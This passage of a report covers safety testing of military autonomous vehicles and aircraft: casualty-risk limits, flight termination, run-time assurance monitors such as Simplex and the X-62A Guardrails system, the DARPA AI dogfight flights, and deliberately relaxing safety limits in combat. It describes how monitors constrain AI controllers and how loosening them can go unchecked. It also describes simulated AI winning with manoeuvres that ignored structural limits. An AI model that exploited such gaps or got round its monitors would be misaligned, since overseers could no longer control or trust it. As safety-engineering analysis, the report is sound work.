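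The casualty area includes a margin for the size of a person, commonly a foot on every side. A drone of three metres by five that falls straight down therefore has a casualty area of about 3.6 × 5.6, or 20 square metres. Suppose that it crashes on one flight in 100 and that ten people live on each square kilometre below. Since 20 square metres is 0.00002 square kilometres,

E = 0.01 × 0.00002 × 10 = 0.000002

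or one casualty in 500,000 flights. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the result is 0.0002, or one casualty in 5,000 flights. Real routes cross areas of different density, so an analyst calculates each leg separately and adds the results.

The 2023 limits for missiles and rockets are as follows:

| Limit | General public | People essential to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties per mission | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
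| Any one person's probability of becoming a casualty, per mission | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected casualties per year | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The council aims to keep the risk to the public no greater than the background risk from comparable activities that people don't choose. Mission-essential people may face as much risk as workers in comparable high-risk occupations. The FAA, which regulates American civil aviation and commercial space launches, also measures launch risk both for the public as a whole and for each individual.

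A small rocket with the drone's figures would pass easily over the countryside, where its risk would be a fiftieth of the public limit. It would fail over the town, where its risk would be 0.0002, twice that limit. The same risk would be allowed if everyone below were essential to the mission, so the limit depends partly on who counts as essential. Trainees may count, but somebody has to justify the designation.

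The individual limit covers cases that the collective one misses. If a failed rocket would land at a random point within the 100,000 square metres around the launch pad, a lone shepherd in that area would face a risk of 0.01 × 20 ÷ 100,000, or two in a million. That is twice the individual limit for the public, but the expected number of casualties is only a fiftieth of the collective limit. The council has a separate criterion for accidents that could hurt many people at once. The matrix in MIL-STD-882E has no equivalent for multiple deaths.

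For drones, the Range Commanders Council instead requires fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours. If the cargo drone flies over the countryside for an hour, its 0.000002 expected casualties are twice that limit, and it would not be allowed to fly. A rocket with the same figure would be well within its own limit.

The gap is understandable, because a drone may fly for thousands of hours while a range launches relatively few rockets. The drone limit also comes from the safety record of crewed aircraft. According to the *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement*, crashes of US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours between 1980 and 1998. The comparison with aircraft dates back to at least 1949, when Congress authorised a missile range and congressional records included an assurance that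 test flights would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead".

None of these calculations includes a pilot, so a system being uncrewed is not in itself a reason to loosen the test limits that protect people below.

### Why the failure probability is the weakest input

Testers can measure a drone's dimensions and count the people on a range, but both inputs need care. If the drone glides 18 metres over its last six feet of descent and then slides for 30 metres, its casualty area grows from 20 to about 290 square metres. Census figures can be years out of date, and they don't capture the crowds in a stadium or on a beach in summer. An analyst can allow for these problems by assuming a long slide and a full stadium.

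Failure probability is harder to determine. As with the truck's failure-free encounters, 100 hours of flight without a failure would let the army say with 95 per cent confidence only that the drone fails less than about 0.03 times per hour. Showing that the rate is below the 0.01 in the example would take 300 failure-free hours. To meet the drone limit over the countryside with one-hour flights, the army would have to show a rate below 0.005, which would take about 600 failure-free hours. Over the town, it would need 60,000, or almost seven years of continuous flight.

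This method assumes that the drone's properties and the stresses on it stay constant. The supplement warns that both may change during a new drone's first flights, and learned software makes the problem last much longer. If engineers retrain the drone's vision component after 300 hours, they can still use those hours as evidence about the engine and the wings, but they need a separate argument for counting them as evidence about the new software.

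Failures of learned software also tend to depend on conditions. An engine part may wear out at a fairly predictable rate, whereas a vision component might work perfectly at noon and fail whenever the sun is low. Three hundred flights at noon would not reveal this fault. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red.

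When a vehicle has no record, analysts may use a similar vehicle's record or a standard figure. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 420*, a risk analysis for civilian launch sites, sets the failure probability of guided orbital rockets at a constant 0.10. Such figures are more useful for rockets than for aircraft that run learned software, because two such aircraft of the same shape may fail for entirely different reasons.

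The missile criteria include a rule for uncertainty, but it isn't much help when the failure rate is unknown. The Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the uncertainty in a calculated launch risk can span several orders of magnitude. Yet a test range may skip the uncertainty analysis if its risk estimate is below a third of the collective limit. Suppose the example rocket flies over 100 people per square kilometre. The estimated risk is 0.00002, a fifth of the limit, so the analysis isn't required. If the rocket fails ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the true risk is twice the limit. The council reduces this danger by favouring cautious estimates and recommending precautions even when the calculated risk is low, but a cautious estimate still requires some idea of how high the failure rate could be.

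Testers can avoid guessing the cargo drone's crash rate by assuming a worst case of one crash per flight hour. At that rate, it meets the drone limit only where there is less than one person per 20 square kilometres, which in practice means empty ground.

### Containment and rules for stopping

With containment, testers accept that the drone may crash and ensure that nobody is underneath. Ranges typically use it for flight tests, for high-risk operations and when they can't predict the probability of failure. Somebody has to make sure the ground is empty by patrolling it, watching it on video or fencing it off.

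Test planners also have to ensure that the drone can't leave the range. The most dependable way may be to give it too little fuel to reach the edge. A geofence, a boundary programmed into the drone's navigation system, is more flexible but requires accurate position data. If the drone's satellite receiver reports a position two kilometres too far west, the drone can cross the eastern boundary without its software detecting it.

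A range may therefore require a separate flight termination system, which ends the flight on command. Reviewers ask whether it has its own antenna, receiver and power supply, and whether its radio signal reaches as far as the drone can fly. They also ask what happens if its battery fails. A system that ends the flight when it loses power protects people outside the range, but it sometimes destroys a working drone.

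The size of the exclusion zone depends partly on how the flight ends. Suppose the drone crosses its boundary at 40 metres per second and a height of 500 metres, and the safety officer needs five seconds to react. The drone covers 200 metres in that time. If the termination system makes it tumble, it falls for about ten seconds and lands about 400 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. If the system only cuts the engine and the drone glides ten metres for every metre it descends, it could travel another five kilometres. The range would then need a buffer of 5.2 kilometres instead of 600 metres.

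Terminating a flight can also endanger people, because the falling wreckage may hit them. The council therefore wants ranges to assess the risk to people when the safety officer terminates a flight according to the rules. If ending a flight as soon as the rocket strays would drop the wreckage on a village, a rule that requires this might be worse than one that waits a few seconds.

The rules for stopping have to be clear before take-off, since a safety officer may have only seconds to apply them. Possible grounds for termination include the loss of all tracking data, an inability to keep the drone within the range by other means, and the drone's failure to fly to its home point after losing its link. Reviewers also check that the criteria won't lead someone to destroy a drone that is working properly. Less drastic rules suspend the test. For drones, the Range Commanders Council requires the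 team to define safety limits in advance and assign people to monitor them, with the power to stop the operation if someone exceeds a limit or skips a precaution.

The same reasoning applies to the truck, although these range standards contain no equivalent casualty limit for it. Testers can fence the track, keep the fuel tank nearly empty and fit a remote stop that acts on the brakes without going through the driving software. If the remote stop loses its radio signal, the truck should brake. Onboard monitors can add further protection, but testers shouldn't count a monitor as independent if it uses the same camera as the driving software.

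When a range can neither contain a drone nor calculate the risk it poses, the council allows a qualitative analysis. The decision authority must understand the limits of that analysis and accept the remaining risk. If nobody has a compelling need for the data, the range must avoid the hazardous test.

### Widening the limits after each success

Flight testers approach the limits of an aircraft's design gradually. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, describes the usual sequence. After taxi tests at low and high speed, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they have the most confidence in the design and their models, and then move step by step to more demanding conditions, a process called envelope expansion. The results determine the operating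 limits for ordinary crews, which may be narrower than the limits the testers reached.

The cargo drone might first fly empty in light wind, then half loaded, then fully loaded, and only later in strong wind. After each step, the engineers compare the measured stresses and control responses with their predictions. If the drone behaves as predicted, they take the next step. If it shakes more than expected, they stop and find out why, even if it landed safely.

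Successful steps are strong evidence because physics lets engineers predict what happens between the test points. An aircraft that is stable at 100 knots and at 120 knots is very likely to be stable at 110, and engineers can usually explain why. Learned software, however, may have no physical model that consistently predicts its output between two tested conditions. A vision component could recognise a landing pad at noon and at six in the evening but miss it at five, when a shadow falls across it.

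The number of conditions is also much larger. Five speeds and five altitudes give 25 combinations, but a drone's behaviour may also depend on light, rain, ground colour, nearby vehicles and other factors. Thirteen factors with five settings each give about 1.2 billion combinations. The Department of Defense puts the possible total for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions. Testers can fly only a tiny sample, so they have to choose conditions that are likely to reveal a fault and use simulation to search for others.

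The department recommends starting mostly with simulated components and gradually adding real equipment and people as the system matures. Engineers can crash a simulated drone a thousand times in a night without hurting anyone, but the simulator may leave out conditions that confuse the real camera. Success in simulation is therefore a reason to try the next live step under containment, but only weak evidence that the step is safe.

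Testers can also try the software on a surrogate, an established vehicle that stands in for the new one. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, recommends both surrogates and run-time assurance. It also favours a "pilot training approach", since the software often does work that testers used to assume a trained pilot would do. A student pilot earns permission for one task at a time, such as flying circuits before flying across country. Testers could widen the drone's limits similarly, by task as well as by speed or wind.

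A learning system can lose old abilities as it acquires new ones, unlike a student pilot, who doesn't normally forget how to land when learning to navigate. The Department of Defense calls this loss "catastrophic forgetting" and warns that test results for a system that keeps learning describe it only as it was when tested. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid anything brown. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a brown field.

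Most systems don't learn while deployed, but engineers still update them. A team can limit retesting by isolating safety-critical code from the rest, so that a change to the cargo display doesn't require new flight tests. Isolation helps less when engineers retrain the vision component, because the update may alter its response to any image. The team should then return to narrower limits and repeat at least a sample of the earlier steps, including the ones that went well. How far back to go is a matter of judgement, and caution slows testing. If a full series of steps takes six weeks and the developers release an update every fortnight, testers who restart after every update will never reach the edge of the envelope.

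Testers disagree somewhat about how to handle this pressure. Livermore and Leonard call "fail fast" important because developers need early feedback. The Department of Defense blames a "fail fast" culture of impatience for fragile systems that fail in dangerous ways. The two positions are compatible if early failures happen in simulation or over empty ground and engineers investigate each one before widening the limits, but they conflict if a fast schedule becomes a reason to skip steps.

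### What testers can borrow from civilian trials

A range commander must judge many kinds of evidence, from crash statistics to the state of a fence. Teams running civilian trials of automated vehicles often organise such evidence in a safety case. The Department of Defense recommends the same method under the name "assurance case". The team starts with a claim, breaks it into narrower claims, and supports each with an argument and evidence. It also records possible objections, which the department calls "defeaters", and answers them.

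A safety case for a trial can claim much less than one for a finished product. The army has to show only that this trial, at this site and with these precautions, is safe enough. It doesn't have to show that the truck reliably stops for people, which may be the question the trial is meant to answer. The supporting claims might be that nobody can enter the track unnoticed, that the remote stop works everywhere on it, and that the truck can't break through the barrier at its permitted speed. An obvious defeater is that an engineer may walk onto the track to fix a sensor. The team could answer it with a key that the engineer must remove from the truck before opening the gate.

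The British Standards Institution published PAS 1881, a specification for the safety of automated-vehicle trials, in 2020 and revised it in 2022. The specification sets out what a safety case should cover, including the vehicle, the place where it will operate and the people who supervise it. An army could use much of this structure for the truck, but it would have to add hazards that civilian trials rarely involve, such as live ammunition, deliberate jamming and soldiers playing attackers. It would also have to update the safety case whenever it widened the limits, because a case that relied on an empty track wouldn't support a trial with role-players.

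A safety case can also give false comfort. The Department of Defense notes that it takes a lot of time to maintain and that overall confidence in it is hard to assess. A reviewer may find 40 well-supported claims and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to include.

Civilian standards for individual components can supply some of the evidence. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, publishes several for drones, including F3322 for parachutes on small drones and F3269 for onboard monitors that keep complex software within safe bounds. These standards are relevant to military tests because a range may ask for proof that a safeguard meets an established reliability standard for its type. If the cargo drone is too heavy for F3322, its team could still use the test methods but would have to justify them for a larger parachute.

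A parachute changes the test boundary even when it meets its standard. If the cargo drone descends from 500 metres at five metres per second, it takes 100 seconds to land. A wind of ten metres per second carries it a kilometre in that time, so the range has to clear more ground downwind than it would for a drone that falls without one.

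## Limits enforced while the system runs, and their effect on what a test shows

Run-time assurance, unlike a fence, changes how the truck drives, because a trusted monitor can override the driving software. This lets testers run the truck closer to people than they could otherwise risk. But once the monitor takes over, testers can't see what the driving software would have done, which may be what they wanted to find out.

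### How a monitor takes over

Engineers call the usual design the Simplex architecture. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its four parts. The primary controller performs well, but engineers may not be able to verify it fully. A backup controller can keep the system safe, a monitor watches for imminent violations, and a switch selects which controller's commands take effect. On the truck, the primary controller is the learned driving software, and the backup simply brakes.

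The driving software proposes a new command many times a second. The monitor calculates whether the truck could still stop in time if it carried out that command until the next check. If so, the command goes through. If not, the switch hands control to the backup, which brakes until the danger has passed.

The backup doesn't have to do the primary controller's job, a point *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. A short braking routine can't deliver ammunition, but engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they can a neural network.

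The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which satisfy every limit, from recoverable ones, in which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. A truck driving at 40 km/h towards a person five metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anyone, but the state isn't recoverable because the truck can't stop in time. The monitor has to switch slightly before the last moment when recovery is possible, because the truck keeps moving between checks.

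Monitors also differ in how they intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes filtering, switching and latched designs. A filtering monitor would reduce the truck's speed just enough to keep it safe. A switching monitor would brake and then return control to the driving software, while a latched one would keep control until a specified condition was met, such as a soldier pressing a reset button. In an ambush, a truck with a latched monitor could stay stopped in the road long after the person in front of it had left. On a test range, latching makes it obvious when the monitor took over from the driving software. A filter lets the test continue, but engineers then have to work out how much of the driving the software did itself.

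### The truck's trigger distance

The monitor must trigger at the truck's stopping distance or earlier. The truck covers *vt* before it brakes, then takes *v/a* seconds to stop at an average speed of *v/2*, so

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the truck covers 5 metres before it brakes and 12.5 metres while braking, or 17.5 metres in all. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second and the half-second delay doesn't already include the wait between checks, the truck needs another metre.

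These figures assume that the brakes work as expected. On wet clay, where the truck might decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 30 metres to stop. Engineers could cover this case with a margin factor of two, which moves the trigger out to 35 metres.

That margin slows the truck. If the sensors again detect people at 25 metres, the truck can travel at up to 44 km/h without a margin and still stop in time on a dry track. With a factor of two, its calculated stopping distance can be no more than 12.5 metres, which limits it to about 30 km/h. At maximum speed, an 80-kilometre delivery would take about 2 hours 43 minutes with the margin instead of 1 hour 49 minutes without it, so the truck would miss its two-hour deadline even on ground where it didn't need the margin.

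A longer-range sensor would let the truck go faster but would not remove the unnecessary stops. Suppose someone steps into the truck's path 40 metres ahead and takes two seconds to cross. At 10 metres per second, the truck is still 20 metres away when the person is clear. A monitor with a 17.5-metre trigger would not intervene, but one with a 35-metre trigger would brake. An enemy could exploit the wider margin by sending people across the road at a fairly safe distance.

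Engineers could instead measure the road's grip and apply the larger margin only on slippery ground. The truck would be faster on dry roads, but the monitor would be more complicated, and a wrong estimate of grip could kill someone. If good measurements support a smaller margin, the army can reduce it without accepting more risk, but reducing it because a convoy is late increases the risk.

The formula also assumes that a stationary truck is a safe truck, which is reasonable on a range but not in an ambush.

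### A hazard analysis of a monitored neural network

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues analysed what could go wrong in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. A safety pilot on board could take control at any time, and a monitor would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside its airspace. Hobbs and colleagues proposed the monitor partly because verifying such a controller by traditional methods might require hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

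Their method, systems theoretic process analysis, covers accidents caused by interactions between parts as well as by broken parts. They first listed the losses they wanted to avoid, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then drew a diagram of every command and report passing between the people, aircraft and software. For each signal, they asked whether it could be unsafe to send it, withhold it, send it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. For each "unsafe control action" they found, they described scenarios that might cause it and wrote requirements to prevent it.

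The analysis assigned hard limits to the monitor, including a minimum distance between the aircraft. It also defined "soft" limits, which were desirable but which the monitor would not enforce:

| Concern | Soft limit for the wingman |
|---|---|
| Separation, within 500 feet horizontally | Nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail |
| Visibility, within 500 feet horizontally | At or below the lead's altitude, so that the safety pilot can see it |
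| Closing speed, between 100 and 300 feet | Less than 10 feet per second |
| Jet wash | At least 50 feet from the lead's path over the previous 60 seconds |

These limits are soft because the risk often depends on how long the wingman breaks them. Crossing the lead's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or make it lose control. Engineers would use these limits to train the neural network, and the safety pilot would decide whether to intervene if the network broke them.

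Several of the unsafe control actions involved wrong or missing information. The lead might send a wrong position, or none, and the wingman would then use bad data to calculate its separation. In others, the monitor might fail to correct a command that would take the wingman too close to the lead or out of its airspace, or it might make a correction that overstressed the aircraft. Under the resulting requirements, the monitor should also activate only when necessary. Someone might enter a new airspace boundary when the wingman was already too close to it to turn away, so Hobbs and colleagues wanted the interface to check each boundary before sending it to the monitor.

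The test aircraft would also have an envelope protection system, which switches off experimental controls when the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as speed, roll and g-force. If those limits are too close to the monitor's, the protection system may end the run before testers can learn whether the monitor works. Hobbs and colleagues left open how much buffer the monitor would need.

The requirement that the monitor's manoeuvres stay within a pilot's physical limits is unusually clear about when it should expire. If engineers intend the design for uncrewed aircraft, the requirement applies "only" to flight tests. The aircraft's structural limits have no such exception, since an uncrewed aircraft can still break apart.

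The analysis is a good guide to what engineers should check, but it doesn't estimate how often anything would go wrong. It also assumes daylight, good weather, a formation of two and no enemy action. An air force would have to repeat the analysis with jamming, false position reports and an opponent trying to trigger the monitor before relying on it in combat.

### Flying against the limits

Test pilots later flew a related type of monitor on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force.

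The monitor, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup command instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from the edge of its safe region, so the pilot has almost full control. It rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. To find that edge, the software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from its current position. This identifies the recoverable states, so engineers don't have to map them all in advance.

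In the reported results, the aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits even when the pilot flew straight at a virtual boundary, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The engineers had capped the g-force that the software could command, but the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than their model assumed. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee depends on the model. A small extra margin could have prevented the overshoots.

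The monitor also had drawbacks similar to those of the truck's margin. It intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

Flights in which a pilot deliberately tries to break a limit are much better evidence that it holds than flights that never approach it. But a human pilot may not issue the same strange commands as an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already applied a related monitor to a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

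### The X-62A air-combat tests

AI software had already flown the X-62A in air-combat tests before the Guardrails flights. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, records 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some of the software came from the laboratory and some from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Department of Defense's advanced research agency. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the laboratory's software fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while DARPA's practised close-range dogfighting against computer-generated aircraft.

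DARPA's software learned to fight in billions of simulations, where it consistently beat human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that those simulations initially lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane". Some of the early victories may therefore have involved turns that would have overloaded a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights. A programme official told ADBR, an Australian defence publication, that the first flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulated results.

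In September 2023, the AI fought a real F-16 flown by a human. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to offensive, nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilot in the X-62A would have had to foresee a collision well before that point to prevent it.

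Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some changes took less than a day. This let engineers correct faults quickly, but it also means that the flights were not 21 repetitions of one test. (Kohler gives 21 as the total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts 21 missions before the dogfights began.)

Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengaged the AI during the dogfights, and the programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control during the run-up either. DARPA said in a video, described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, that the X-62A "never violated human norms for safe flight".

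DARPA's statement is good evidence that an AI can dogfight within rules meant for human crews. Testers had strong reason to apply those rules, because both aircraft carried people. But officials classified the results, including how often the AI won, so outsiders can't tell how much the rules hurt its performance. The flights also didn't establish that the software was safe enough for routine use. The head of the Test Pilot School said at the time that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight.

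The X-62A's AI has since taken on more air combat tasks. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had evaded simulated missile attacks in over 100 planned trials. In April, the aircraft's AI used a live infrared sensor to find another aircraft and steer towards it. It completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. In the earlier dogfights, humans had locked onto the targets. Letting the AI do so makes the test more realistic but adds the risk that the AI will misjudge where the other aircraft is.

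Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme in April tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by its users. The Air Force is now fitting a new radar and expects to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

### What it means when a pilot switches off the AI

Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on testing military AI, described the DARPA programme less favourably in 2025. He said that many of the new behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation led test pilots to "shut off the autonomy and kill the test", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

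This is hard to reconcile with the official account. Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights, so pilots could have stopped earlier flights. But the programme manager said that they never had to take control in those flights either. Perhaps they sometimes chose to switch the AI off when they didn't have to. Wallin was speaking at a public event and, in the published remarks, did not say which flights were involved or how often it happened. The programme's officials knew the flights firsthand but had an interest in reporting a clean record. A log of every disengagement, with the pilot's reason, would settle the question.

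Even a confirmed stop doesn't show why the AI was stopped. Suppose the AI rolls upside down and dives beneath its opponent, and the safety pilot switches it off. The AI may have been about to cause a collision, or the manoeuvre may have been safe but so unlike anything a human would do that the pilot couldn't tell. The AI may also have come closer than the test rules allowed, or been about to pull more g than the pilot could stand, in a manoeuvre that would have been sensible for an uncrewed aircraft in a real fight.

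Engineers can investigate by recreating the moment in simulation and leaving the AI in control. They might run it a thousand times, slightly varying the winds and the opponent's reactions. If the aircraft collide in even 30 of those runs, the pilot was right to be worried. If they never collide, engineers can check whether the AI broke a limit that exists only to protect the people on board. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, so an important one may justify another flight with more distance between the aircraft.

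Human pilots who fly next to an AI wingman need to predict what it will do, because a pilot who can't may swerve into danger. If such a pilot stops a test because a safe manoeuvre looked unfamiliar, the stop is evidence of a problem with the team, not necessarily of poor judgement by the pilot. This matters less for an aircraft that will fight alone. Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators from the beginning instead of waiting for operational tests.

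Stops also distort the statistics because they tend to occur at the most revealing moments. Suppose the army runs its truck through 100 mock ambushes. The monitor stops it in 20, and it gets through in 76 of the other 80. Leaving out the interrupted runs gives a success rate of 95 per cent, and counting them as failures gives 76 per cent. Without the monitor, the rate would have been 96 per cent if the truck had got through safely in all 20. The success rate of the driving software alone is therefore somewhere between 76 and 96 per cent.

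The safety result is just as uncertain. If nobody is hit in any of the 100 runs, this is evidence that the truck is safe with the monitor on. Without the monitor, the driving software might have hit someone in anywhere from none to all of the 20 interrupted runs. An army that plans to disable the monitor in combat can't use that result to justify doing so.

### Limits in the training and limits in the monitor

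Whether an army can later change a limit depends partly on where its engineers put it. They can train the limit into the driving software, for instance by penalising the software in simulation whenever the vehicle comes too close to a person. They can also put the limit in a separate monitor, which doesn't require changing the driving software. In the Have Leash plan, the engineers would have used both methods, with soft limits in the training and hard limits in the monitor.

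A limit in a monitor is usually an explicit number, so an engineer can reduce the truck's trigger distance from 35 metres to 17.5 by changing a setting, without altering the driving software. A trained limit has no such setting. The software may tend to keep 35 metres from people, but that tendency is spread across many numerical values and may fail in conditions that the training didn't cover. Changing it generally requires retraining, which can alter other behaviour.

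The army still has to retest the software if it changes the monitor without retraining. Suppose the software was trained with a monitor that always intervened at 17.5 metres, and the army then reduces the trigger distance to 8 metres. In training, the software never drove at 10 metres per second with a person 12 metres ahead, because the monitor always took over first, so the software may never have learned to brake.

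Experiments on much simpler systems suggest this danger is real. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with run-time assurance always carries a risk of dependence. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), researchers disabled both the monitor's overrides and the related training penalty. One measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and tripled for a quadrotor.

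Training without the monitor also has disadvantages. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends including it, partly because the software then learns on the combined system that engineers will later evaluate, and partly because it can avoid crashes while learning. *FAITH* (2026) supports the first reason. Software trained without the monitor's effects performed worse under the monitor because it hadn't adapted to it. None of these experiments involved a military vehicle, but they suggest that engineers can't treat the software and the monitor as fully independent parts.

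If an army expects to relax a limit in combat, it makes sense to put that limit in the monitor and train the software under both settings. The Have Leash plan included a similar comparison between a neural network trained with the monitor and one trained without it. Permanent limits, such as those set by the strength of an aircraft's wings, can go in both the monitor and the software. A monitor setting that is easy to change creates another risk, because a unit in a hurry could loosen it without anyone repeating the tests.

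Loosening the monitor's limit may also achieve nothing if the system was trained to keep to the same limit. A truck that has learned to wait for people at 35 metres will still wait there after the army moves the monitor's trigger to 17.5 metres. The army would then have given up some protection without getting its convoy through any faster.

### Realistic tests within safety limits

Testers who follow DoD Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, cannot avoid a conflict between realism and safety. They must use "operationally representative" data that includes new conditions and allows for erroneous inputs. Their test plans must account for features of the environment that could push a system outside its expected limits, and live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the AI or poison its data. But the plans must also account for range safety, and a monitor that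 always keeps the system inside its limits prevents testers from seeing how the system behaves outside them.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train DARPA's software for the X-62A dogfights. Testers of such systems can still borrow the manual's methods, but they have to decide for themselves how realistic their tests should be.

Testers can remove every limit in simulation, and the Department expects them to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. But a simulator can be wrong, as DARPA's was when it lacked structural limits. Testers can reduce this problem by predicting the result of each live run and comparing the prediction with the actual result. In the missile-evasion tests, Lockheed Martin used monitoring software to measure how closely the AI's behaviour in flight matched its simulated behaviour. The company described the match as robust, but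 a good match within the limits of the flight tests is weaker evidence about manoeuvres outside them.

Mixed tests put a real system among simulated people or vehicles. In the Have Leash plan, the lead aircraft could be a real plane, a ground simulator with a human pilot, or a computer-generated plane. The wingman would receive a position report in each case. If it flew through a computer-generated lead, the engineers would see a genuine failure without anyone being hurt. The army could do the same with the truck by inserting images of people into its camera feed. It could then remove the stopping rule for those virtual people while an independent monitor continued to protect real ones.

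Tests that mix real and virtual aircraft often leave out sensing. A computer-generated aircraft has no jet wash, and a wingman that receives that aircraft's position over a data link doesn't have to find it with a camera. The X-62A's infrared intercepts needed a real T-38 for this reason. Testers might therefore use virtual targets to test what an AI does at close range, and real targets at a safer distance to test whether it can see them.

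Surrogate vehicles keep the physics and the sensors real while giving testers an established way to recover control. The Air Force is preparing several F-16s for this under a programme called VENOM. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 and that an AI flew one about a month later, with pilots in the cockpit to monitor it. But a test with a pilot on board can't show how an uncrewed fighter would perform in a turn that would make a human pass out. An F-16 also may not handle like the aircraft the AI will eventually fly.

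Testers can recover some of the lost information by recording every intervention, whichever method they use. The Department already requires them to document unexpected behaviour and outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues went further and treated the loss of any signal's data as a hazard, so their design logs what the neural network commanded, what the monitor changed and when it was active. For the truck, a useful record would include its speed, the distance to the person, the command the monitor blocked, the limit that triggered it and the safety operator's explanation. Evaluators could then report the results three ways, counting the interrupted runs as failures, as successes and as unknown.

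Testers can also run a monitor without giving it control. In Have Raider, a 2015 Test Pilot School project, a collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, while a safety pilot provided the actual protection. The army could do the same with the truck, setting the active trigger at 17.5 metres and using a silent monitor to count how many more times a stricter 35-metre trigger would have stopped it. This approach works less well for testing a looser limit. With the active trigger at 35 metres, the truck brakes before anyone can see what would have happened at 17.5 metres, so evidence for the looser limit has to come from simulation, virtual people or dummies on the track.

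## Safety limits that armed forces already relax in combat

Armed forces relaxed some of their safety limits in combat long before vehicles used learned software. They have also designed at least one safety system, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, to stay on in combat. Both kinds of case help in judging whether an army could relax the truck's stopping rule in the same way.

### Battle short

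Many machines shut down automatically when they overheat or develop a fault. In peacetime this usually saves money, because an hour without a radar costs less than a new generator. In battle, a shutdown could leave a unit without its defences. Some military equipment therefore has a "battle short", a switch that bypasses protective shutdowns. The name comes from bridging, or shorting, a fuse before a fight so that it can't blow.

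The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007), a non-binding design handbook, defines a battle short as a way to bypass the interlocks on equipment that "must not be shut down or the mission function will fail". Interlocks cut the power when someone opens an access door or removes a cover, so bypassing them can endanger a technician as well as the machine. To limit the danger, the department advises designers to enclose any assembly that runs at more than 500 volts and to fit it with interlocks that nobody can bypass.

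Designers also decide in advance which faults the switch overrides, and the crew decides when to use it. According to *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, an Army manual for a generator that powers a radar, the generator in battle short mode keeps running despite faults in oil pressure, engine temperature, generator temperature, voltage or battery charging. It still shuts down if it is overloaded, if its frequency is too high or too low, or if it has a reserve-power fault.

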